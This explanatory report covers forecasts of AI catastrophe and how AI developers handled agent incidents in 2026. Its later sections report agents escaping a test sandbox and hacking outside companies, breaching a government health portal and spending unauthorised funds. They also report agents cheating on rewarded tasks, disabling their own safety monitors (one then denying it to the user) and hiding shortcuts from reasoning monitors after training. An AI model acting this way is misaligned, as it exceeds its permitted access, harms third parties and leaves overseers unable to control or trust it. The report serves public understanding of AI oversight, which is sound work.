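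The Institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term fears deserved more trust, but it found almost no correlation between the two. The differences in skill were small and there were only 38 questions, so the Institute could have missed a real link. For now, though, outsiders can't use what Goldman thought might be their best kind of evidence. The risk of an AI catastrophe depends on how soon AI becomes very powerful and on what happens afterwards, but the resolved questions tested only forecasts of AI's progress.

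Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median guess was that AI would first solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, with a computer-checked proof. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a few months earlier, top forecasters had given AI a 5% chance of solving one within the year. Todd checked forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters had underestimated AI most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic. Todd is a forecaster himself and includes his own misses.

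### Forecasts of an AI catastrophe in 2026

Since June 2025 the Institute has also surveyed a larger group every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's first report, covers 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people in the technology industry. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The table compares the median answers with those from 2022 and with forecasts by four AI models.

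| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.1% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, no scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts' estimate for 2100 is five times higher if AI progress is rapid. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated the speed of that progress, so by the experts' own reasoning, the panel's overall figure of 5% may be too low.

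The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave that a 62% chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave it 70%, so superforecasters don't rate every AI risk lower than experts do. Some panellists expected such accidents to lead to protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the next survey, which covered benefits instead of catastrophes.

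Some of the more alarming figures in the news are high because they use a broad definition of catastrophe. The University of Queensland (2026) announced that experts thought 18 of 24 types of AI risk were more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes if nobody acted to reduce them over the next five years. In that study, a loss of $100 billion, a million deaths or the global collapse of democracy each counted as a catastrophe. A million deaths is far fewer than a tenth of humanity, which is about 800 million people.

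The AI models' forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). On ordinary questions, such models now do about as well as the best people. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by a margin that could easily be due to luck. But that record is little evidence of how well the models forecast AI catastrophes. The models also learned from human writing, probably including earlier forecasts of this kind, so their agreement with the human experts is weak confirmation, like the agreement of Goldman's disciples.

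### Asking people about very small probabilities

A question's wording can change the answer more than expertise does. In a survey of the public linked to the 2022 tournament, the Institute asked some people for the chance of extinction as a percentage and others for odds, such as 1 in 1,000. Estimates given as odds were about a million times lower.

A likely reason is that each format suggests a range of sensible answers. Most percentages people see in daily life are between 1 and 99, while odds remind them of rare events such as lottery wins and lightning strikes. Someone who thinks an event is possible but very unlikely might write 1% when asked for a percentage and 1 in 10 million when asked for odds. Example probabilities printed beside a question could have a similar effect.

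An employee of the Institute thought the wording had probably affected the tournament's participants less, because the experts already held opinions and superforecasters are used to probabilities. This is plausible, but he offered no test of it. A reader replied that the effect could be far weaker among experts and still change their answers a thousandfold. The employee said there had been very little research on forecasting low probabilities, and the Institute has since been developing better methods. Until someone repeats the experiment with specialists, the difference between 3% and 0.38% is much less certain than it appears.

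Smaller, more frequent catastrophes are somewhat easier to forecast. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. These estimates are still guesses, but a probability of 0.3% is easier to think about than one in a billion, and history offers a few cases for comparison.

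### Why specialists rate the danger higher

The people responsible for the dangerous work at NASA and in Fouchier's laboratory gave very low estimates of the risk, but many AI insiders give high ones. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, another prominent researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

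Hubinger and Christiano are hard to accuse of complacency, but they could be overestimating the risk, and being alarmed does not prove that someone takes good precautions.

These warnings are also less credible than Paul Berg's caution about recombinant DNA, because Berg delayed his own experiments, whereas an AI researcher can announce a 10% risk and continue working. Harford points out that forecasts are a good way to get attention, and that the AI industry gets plenty of it. But an employee who says the company's product may kill everyone also risks new regulation and angry colleagues, so self-interest does not clearly favour high or low estimates.

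Selection may explain more of the gap. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a threat to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A reader of the Institute's announcement suggested that joining a months-long tournament was a more unusual choice for a busy scientist than for someone who forecasts as a hobby. The experts who signed up may therefore have been unusually open to strange ideas. The 2026 panel is larger and draws on more professions, and its estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is less than half that of the 2022 AI experts, despite four years of rapid progress. The two groups answered different questions at different times, but the lower estimate is roughly what one would expect if the earlier group had been unusually worried.

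Self-selection into the field doesn't show that the worried experts are wrong, since some of them presumably joined because they found its arguments convincing. Superforecasters were also selected, for their accuracy on short-term questions, where assuming that little will change often works. They were slower than the experts to see how fast AI was changing.

### Whether governments should use these probabilities

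Critics think numbers like Hubinger's should carry no authority. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that they sound scientific but have no data behind them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give the fullest version of the argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They hold that a government may not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so it must be able to explain any probability it acts on.

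They see three ways to justify a probability. Insurers count past accidents, but no past event is comparable to extinction caused by AI. For asteroids, scientists can combine records of thousands of small impacts with the physics of large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The remaining way is personal judgement, and experts' judgements differ widely. Among the tournament's AI experts, the middle half of the estimates of the probability of extinction ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The written explanations contained speculation about how AI might take over, with hardly any quantitative models.

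Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good track record would not help, because scoring cannot detect people who exaggerate tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other never goes below a minimum ε, such as 1%. With a 1% minimum, the second overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, but the minimum affects only about one question in 100 and barely changes the score each time. Under a common scoring rule, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, their average scores differ by about ε². Over N questions, luck alone moves an average score by about √(0.1/N). For luck to be much smaller than the real difference, N has to be around 1/ε⁴, which is 100 million questions when ε is 0.01.

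The calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. A test made up entirely of rare events would need fewer still. If someone gave a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none happened, the forecasts would look too high, by the same 3/n rule that applies to a clean reactor record. So a test can in principle detect exaggerated forecasts, at least for ordinary rare events. Skill at forecasting those events may not carry over to human extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts are harder to answer on that point.

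They suspect that forecasters also lean high because of the logarithmic scoring rule. It gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so people who are unsure may report a higher probability to be safe. But leaning high is not always a mistake. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should report about 0.5%, which is half the high figure but about 5,000 times the low one.

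Reciprocal scoring looks weaker. It should produce honest answers if thinking hard brings people closer to the truth and they have no easier way to guess what others will say. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that thinking helps much when there is so little evidence. The 2022 medians are also public now, so future participants can base their guesses on those.

They say that if either group deserves any weight, it should be the superforecasters, because earlier research found that domain experts forecast worse. The later check on the tournament's first 38 questions does not support this preference, since the two groups were about equally accurate and the experts did better on AI.

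A reader of the essay raised a broader objection. Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident of that. Ord and colleagues' argument supports the reader. Showing that an estimate of 3% is unreliable does not show that the true risk is tiny, just as finding a flaw in a safety argument does not show that disaster is likely.

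Narayanan and Kapoor mention that forecasters might also underestimate the danger, but set this aside because they put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. This is reasonable when a government wants to limit what people may do. But the people a technology might kill could also ask its makers for proof that it is safe. NASA's managers should have had to provide such proof before Challenger's launch.

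The disagreement about policy is narrower than it sounds. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose measures that would help whether the risk is large or negligible, and the reader would add only that the measures should be adequate if it is large. They also support forecasts of measurable milestones, and Narayanan later co-wrote *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, which consists mostly of questions about such milestones. Harford doubts that exchanging estimates of doom is useful, but he thinks smaller losses can be observed and might reveal something about larger ones.

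Another reader pointed out that a government can't work out what any policy would achieve from a single probability of doom. Forecasters can ask what an asteroid would do if nobody acted, but there is no obvious equivalent for AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, as part of making a product that works. A more useful forecast would compare the risk with and without a particular measure. The biology specialists tried this, and thought that safeguards on AI models and screening of synthetic DNA orders could together bring the yearly risk of a large epidemic back down from 1.5% to about 0.4%. A government could act on that estimate without first settling how likely AI is to kill everyone.

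## What AI developers' record shows about their precautions

Safeguards reduce a risk only if people use them. AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, had several embarrassing failures in 2026, and some developers published detailed accounts of what went wrong. Those accounts are better evidence about the developers' precautions than their employees' estimates of the chance of catastrophe.

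### What AI researchers believe and what they have read

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people who worked on AI and got 111 responses, mostly from academics. Eighteen respondents worked in industry and ten were AI safety researchers. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% thought people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Only 17% thought safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

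Many respondents did not know the arguments well. Some 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. (The survey's abstract says only 21% had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it at least fairly well.) A third were equally unfamiliar with the alignment problem, the basic problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people want.

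Not knowing a term is weak evidence of ignorance. About 43% were just as unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in machine-learning theory. 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, so some of them must have accepted much of the argument for instrumental convergence without knowing the term.

Field suggests that people doubt the danger partly because they haven't read about it. Of those who knew the research on supervising very capable AI, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving system, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The ten safety researchers among the respondents, most of whom came through Field's own fellowship programme, could also account for some of the gap. Field gave each respondent one of four short passages to read, two of them about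 the dangers of AI, and their opinions hardly changed.

The survey had a response rate of about 10%, so it may also have attracted people who were already interested in the subject. But the larger expert panel of 2026 put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5%, so concern extends beyond one small sample.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by taking actions on a computer, such as running programs or using websites. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, working as agents, could exploit software flaws. The agents got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

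OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a missed early warning. In late May, one of the company's teams saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, agents took down an internal service, but the leaders handling that problem did not understand the significance of what the other team had seen. The security team had rebuilt the service by 8 July and OpenAI resumed the tests, but agents found another way out the day the rebuilt service was ready.

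Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had hacked it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), an OpenAI security engineer later said that staff had not realised until then that their models had broken out again. OpenAI connected the hack to its models on 20 July, a day after one of its own alarms went off.

OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT models can make such behaviour over a hundred times rarer. Some safeguards have to be removed when testing for dangerous abilities, since otherwise the test measures the safeguards. That does not explain the lack of monitoring, because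 monitoring alone does not stop a model from showing what it can do.

Some of the problem was technical. Developers train agents partly by rewarding them when they succeed, and agents sometimes learn to get the reward by cheating. OpenAI found that this cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. The agents also rarely gave up. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Nobody yet knows how to train agents that reliably stop when a task is impossible, but people chose to set those tasks and to leave the agents unsupervised.

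Both complacency and carelessness seem to have played a part. OpenAI only began requiring monitoring for such tests afterwards, so its staff may not have broken any rule by leaving it out. They trusted the test environment more than the evidence justified. Failing to pass on the warning from May looks more like carelessness, because the company already had a plan for responding to AI safety incidents.

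Anthropic had similar trouble when its models hacked outside companies in three cases. It blamed a mistake by Irregular, a contractor that had left the models with internet access during tests. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both developers attributed much of what happened to minor operational mistakes and to tasks so hard that agents resorted to cheating.

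### Nineteen cases and an Australian health portal

OpenAI then set up a public list of its agents' misbehaviour. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 cases by 16 October. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. The four newest entries all described incidents from June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of these until August or September.

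In one case, which OpenAI marked as critical, an agent got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, an agent spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that its testers had not given it. In both cases, the agent's written reasoning had included the question of whether this was allowed. A second AI model that graded the agent's work did not consistently flag the hospital download. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that cheating spreads when the grader misses it, because the agent still gets the reward and becomes more likely to cheat again.

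No one yet knows how to write a grader that catches every kind of cheating, but keeping agents off the live internet during training and testing is much easier, and OpenAI did it soon after these incidents. Its speed suggests that it could have done this before they happened. Its detection also seems to have improved, since a case from 6 October was on the list within ten days.

The best-documented delay concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and texts that the government released to parliament. On 19 June, an agent researching medical spending broke into a portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, during a review of billions of test and training runs. OpenAI told the Australian government 29 days after that, by emailing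 an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Officials noticed the email the next day, but the prime minister's office did not hear about it for nine days.

ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) quotes the prime minister's complaint that OpenAI had taken "way too long". The harm was small. The agent saw no personal information, and a minister called the data "not particularly sensitive". Australia's security agencies also missed the breach.

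The agent's behaviour was a technical failure, and searching billions of runs for similar cases takes time. But after discovering that its agent had broken into a government computer, the company took 29 days to report it. That delay is harder to excuse, because reporting a break-in doesn't require a theory of alignment.

### Agents that weakened their monitors

After July, OpenAI relied heavily on monitoring. In October it reported two cases in which agents had weakened the monitors during routine programming work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards but treated ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. One had been told not to send messages while searching a chat program and took this as a reason to silence security alerts. The other removed a monitor and then told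 the user that it hadn't.

OpenAI said its agents might have disabled their safety monitors out of "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had also seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off. An agent that takes instructions too literally and one that tends to avoid oversight would need different remedies, and OpenAI could not tell which it had. People were also at fault, because they had given the agents enough access to switch off their own monitors. OpenAI says it is now making this harder for agents to do.

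Monitors that read a model's reasoning also work only if the model writes down what it is doing. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. The model discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

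Staff applied the penalty by mistake, but its effect was a technical problem that more care could not have solved, because nobody knows how to punish a visible sign of misbehaviour without also teaching a model to hide it. Google's usual policy is not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and it published the mistake as an example of why. A developer that made the same mistake without noticing would see fewer warning signs and might conclude that its model had become safer.

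### How often different models cheat

Comparisons between developers are fairer when an outsider gives all their models the same test. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, had run separate tests on older models. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that each of those models had 475 attempts.

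| Test | Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Gray Swan | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gray Swan | Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gray Swan | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gray Swan | Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |
| AI Security Institute | GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 14.1% |
| AI Security Institute | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 11.4% |
| AI Security Institute | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 12.6% |
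| AI Security Institute | Claude 4.7 Opus (Anthropic) | 9.1% |

Every model in the table cheated at least some of the time, so cheating remains an unsolved technical problem. But the highest rate in Gray Swan's figures is almost 80 times the lowest, which suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce it. Even between two Google models, the rates differ by a factor of nearly eight. A developer that releases a model with a rate above 50% cannot simply blame the state of the science, although the figures alone don't show whether it knew the rate or what it tried.

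The Institute's three results for OpenAI are so close that the differences could be due to chance. CyberScoop reports that cheating there was unrelated to how capable a model was, and that the researchers attributed it to training methods. OpenAI's rate in Gray Swan's tests is far lower, but the two organisations used different tasks, so real progress may explain only part of the drop.

Even a rate as low as 0.8% would produce 8,000 cases of cheating in a million runs, though ordinary work may offer fewer opportunities to cheat than these scenarios. Tests could also understate how often a model cheats if it behaves better when it is being tested. OpenAI found agents in the July incident reasoning about how the test would score them.

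### Evidence of care

Developers have also taken precautions that disrupted their own work. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI locked away the main model involved, paused an important stage of training for models it intended to release, and moved staff to security and alignment. In late August, its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most serious alerts to stop the activity that triggered them unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

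OpenAI also withdrew another unreleased model from internal use after it misbehaved, although staff had found it useful. One employee said this "bodes quite well for safety". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agreed that the withdrawal was good news, but thought it was bad news that anyone found such a basic step encouraging.

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before the announcement, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. They did not announce a pause in the research. These precautions show care about what outsiders might do with a discovery, but they are weaker evidence that a developer can control its own agents, which was the problem in July.

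Like Paul Berg's pause, these precautions are more credible because developers gave something up to take them, but OpenAI took some of its precautions only after another company had been hacked. Sam Altman, its chief executive, has called this "a good time to slow down" and said that the company has shifted a lot of computing power to alignment research and monitoring. Mowshowitz suspects that misbehaviour had become too obvious to ignore. If he is right, the response is less admirable, though the new precautions are still just as useful.

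### Why a developer that looks for failures appears worse

Almost everything outsiders know about the 19 cases comes from OpenAI. Suppose a developer has F failures in a year, notices a share d of them, and publishes a share q of those it notices. Then

published cases = F × d × q.

The number of failures a developer publishes depends on how many it notices and chooses to disclose, as well as how many it has. A careful developer might have 40 failures, notice 30 and publish 20. A careless one might have 200, notice 20 and publish two. Judged by published cases, the careless developer would look ten times safer despite having five times as many failures. The same problem affects counts of laboratory infections, of which the United States reports far more than China.

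METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by a group that evaluates AI models, shows how strong the bias can be. It includes 24 incidents from public documents, of which 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts mostly reflect who had published enough detail for METR to use. They don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's, or that other companies' agents never do.

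OpenAI has not disclosed every incident either. From mid-May, its agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language wiki about programming. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the edits only after a Reuters story in which employees said they had known about them for weeks. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company had not disclosed them because the case was similar to ones it had already shared. Fortune (2026) reports that outside researchers then traced OpenAI's agents to 12 more websites.

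OpenAI's explanation has some merit, since a second case of the same fault may teach engineers little. But outsiders need to know how often a fault occurs, and the wiki's owner would presumably have wanted to know who was editing it. TechRadar quotes OpenAI as admitting that it had treated misalignment "largely as a research question", to be discussed in research papers. In September OpenAI adopted a framework for disclosing incidents and published its first six reports under it.

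Searches by outsiders could help estimate how many incidents a developer has missed. Suppose the developer finds 20 incidents, outside researchers independently find 12, and three are on both lists. The developer has then found a quarter of the outsiders' cases. If it has also found about a quarter of all incidents, there were about 80. Biologists use a similar method to estimate fish populations, by marking some fish and counting how many appear in the next catch. The estimate fails if some incidents are easier for everyone to find, and outsiders can rarely see what happens inside a company's network. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what incident reports should contain and what records developers should keep for investigators. Following these recommendations would make such comparisons easier.

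The details of a published incident are more informative than the number of incidents a developer publishes. OpenAI's failure to heed the warning in May counts against it, whatever its competitors are hiding. But it would be unfair to conclude that OpenAI is more careless than they are, because a competitor that publishes nothing may have ignored more such warnings.

### Whether developers will fix problems in time

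Optimists expect developers to notice and fix problems as they arise. They argue that companies want products that work, and that no sane person would knowingly run a system that was going to kill them. They add that researchers can learn from small failures long before an AI system is powerful enough to cause a large one.

Sceptics expect developers to patch each failure quickly without changing the methods that produced it. Mowshowitz calls this sitting on "a time bomb". Some think only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would change how developers work, and fear that an AI system able to cause one might already be close to causing a global catastrophe.

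The events of July support both sides. The sceptics were right about OpenAI's first response, which was to fix one fault and restart its tests. The agents soon found another way out. But the company then changed its training and monitoring after an incident that killed nobody, so the sceptics were at least partly wrong about what it would take to get a better response. OpenAI is also trying to address causes, for example by rewarding agents that recognise an impossible task and stop.

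Competition limits how long a developer is willing to wait. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* quotes OpenAI's view that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". The admission includes no point at which to stop. By mid-October, seven weeks after reporting that its largest training run was on hold, OpenAI had a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. The agent that removed its monitor and denied doing so was running on GPT-6 Astra.

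When theory is weak, it is harder to tell whether a fix has worked. The Los Alamos physicists could choose pessimistic values for every uncertain number and show that the air still would not ignite. Nobody can do an equivalent calculation for an AI agent. After agents also cheated on tasks unrelated to hacking, Jeffrey Ladish of the research group Palisade told Shepparton News that this was more worrying, just as a pupil who cheats in every class is more worrying than one who cheats in a single subject. If the cheating has a common cause, fixing it separately on each kind of test will not remove that cause.

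Fixing problems as they arise works well when failures are visible and small. Google's mistake shows that training can make failures less visible, and more capable agents could make them larger. The optimists' case therefore depends on detection improving at least as fast as the agents do. OpenAI's detection has improved since June, but six months is too short to establish a trend.

### The comparison with bridges, rockets and air traffic

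Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill everyone, think AI developers fall far below the standards of other engineers. *We Know What It Looks Like*, on the book's website, compares AI companies with American aviation, which has more than 44,000 flights a day and about one fatal accident a year. The report on an aviation accident can run to nearly 200 pages and cover details as small as a crack in a single fan blade. Yudkowsky and Soares write that AI companies instead offer "vaguely reassuring platitudes."

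*Making Sense of the Death Race* compares the risks that people have been willing to accept in other fields, such as bridge building, with an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%.

| Standard | Highest acceptable chance | People at risk | Amodei's 10% is higher by a factor of |
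|---|---|---|---|
| NASA crewed launch: death of the crew | 1 in 270 | Volunteers | 27 |
| Bridge: serious structural failure in 50 years | 1 in 100,000 | People using the bridge | 10,000 |
| Compton's limit for igniting the atmosphere | 3 in a million | Everyone | About 33,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares think people at AI companies have grown used to risks that would horrify a bridge engineer, much as NASA's managers got used to damaged seals. They add that founders of new companies tend to be optimists, and that a young field has few hard facts against which to check their optimism.

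Their examples from history present the older fields more favorably than the record justifies. Nobody at Los Alamos seems to have calculated whether the bomb met Compton's limit, and NASA's managers vastly underestimated the shuttle's risk. Safe industries often learned their safety habits from disasters, so it is unsurprising that a new industry lacks such habits. But this is reassuring only if AI developers can also learn from disasters, and Yudkowsky and Soares believe that humanity will get only one try with superhuman AI.

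One could also reply that Amodei's number is a guess about the whole future of AI, not a standard that Anthropic has set for a product. Nobody can calculate the risk from AI the way engineers can calculate the chance that a bridge will fall, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that numbers like Amodei's are guesses. But an engineer who couldn't calculate whether a bridge would stand would not usually be allowed to open it.

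Developers also argue that someone else would build the technology if they didn't. Elon Musk, who has long warned about AI, said in 2025 that he would "rather be a participant" than a spectator. If one company's withdrawal would barely change the total risk, its own contribution may be much smaller than 10%. But every company can make the same argument, and together they produce the whole risk. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people who believed they were in such a trap would at least propose a treaty. In September 2026 Altman and other company heads asked the United Nations to regulate AI, which partly answers that complaint.

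Strict standards also have drawbacks. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in a footnote that aviation standards may be too strict, because looser ones would make flights cheaper and save lives overall by getting more people to fly instead of drive. AI might likewise save many lives through better medicine, and some of those lives would be lost if it were delayed. That could justify accepting more risk than a bridge engineer would, though the people at risk have not agreed to it.

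The charge that developers are not "even mildly cautious" no longer fits all the evidence. OpenAI's account of the July incident includes a timeline, an analysis of causes and a separate technical report, much like an aviation accident report, and the company brought in outside investigators. An airline, though, would have had to report an accident.

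## Outside review of AI developers' risk assessments

AI developers decide for themselves whether their models are safe enough to release. They write the standard, run the tests and announce the result, much as NASA's own test directors certified its quarantine laboratory. Outsiders now check parts of this process, usually by invitation. Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 shows how much of it they can see, and that they can do little if they disagree with the developer.

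### How Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic has two danger thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, called CB-1 and CB-2 in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the version before Mythos 5.2. A model crosses CB-1 if it could give serious help with known types of weapon, and CB-2 if it could do so with new ones. Anthropic's best models had already crossed CB-1, but it remained open whether Mythos 5.2 had crossed CB-2.

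Anthropic can change these thresholds. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to the thresholds for novel weapons and for AI that automates AI research. Revising a threshold can be sensible, because a company may learn that the old one measured the wrong thing. But a revision can also relax the standard, as when NASA changed its rule for the shuttle's engines after the turbine blades began to crack. An outsider would have to compare the old and new wording to see whether Anthropic had relaxed its standard.

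Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the test results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants had 16 hours to complete a difficult scientific task with the model's help. One task involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths, so presumably nobody had to design a weapon. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without the newer model. But no report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers of little relevance and overestimated how new its ideas were.

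Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but wants to know what score would have changed that conclusion. Unless Anthropic names that score in advance, outsiders can't tell whether the model was just below the threshold or far below it.

He also doubts that this method would catch a sudden change before it happened, because someone may find a way around the failures that now hold the models back. Suppose a weapons project has ten steps, all of which must succeed. With a model's help, a team has a 95% chance of completing each of nine steps, but only a 5% chance on the tenth, which takes good scientific judgement. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the project is

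0.95⁹ × 0.05 ≈ 0.03.

If a new model raises the tenth step to 95% as well, the chance becomes

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

The average score over the ten steps has risen only from 86% to 95%, but the project is now 19 times as likely to succeed. An evaluator who watched the average would see another modest improvement. Testing the weakest step separately would help if the evaluator had identified it correctly. A developer could also set warning levels below the threshold and promise to add safeguards when a model reached one.

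Developers sometimes have too little time for their best tests. In an online post about Opus 5, another Anthropic model, Mahajan complains that Anthropic skipped the slow studies with human participants for lack of time, even though the model matched or beat Mythos 5 on almost every automated test. He accepts Anthropic's conclusion about how dangerous the model is but calls the reasoning behind it "deeply flawed".

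The last step was the decision to release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing research in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. The risk to the public therefore depends partly on how well the safeguards work and how carefully Anthropic vets applicants, which a reviewer could not judge from the test results alone.

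### Where outsiders can take part

Each stage of the assessment requires a different kind of access.

| Stage | What an outsider could check | Access needed | Outsiders' part at Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | Whether it is clear and strict enough | The draft policy | Anthropic could change it without their consent |
| Testing the model | Whether the tests bring out its full abilities | The unreleased model, without safeguards | METR and Britain's AI Security Institute ran some tests |
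| Writing the risk report | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion | Internal data, staff and the unredacted report | METR reviewed one section |
| Deciding on release | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Legal power to delay or forbid release | No American agency had this power |

Testers need a version of the model without safeguards because a model that refuses to answer can appear not to know the answer. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that some newer models score below older ones from the same family on biology tests because developers have trained them to refuse risky requests. The newer models are still improving on the questions they do answer.

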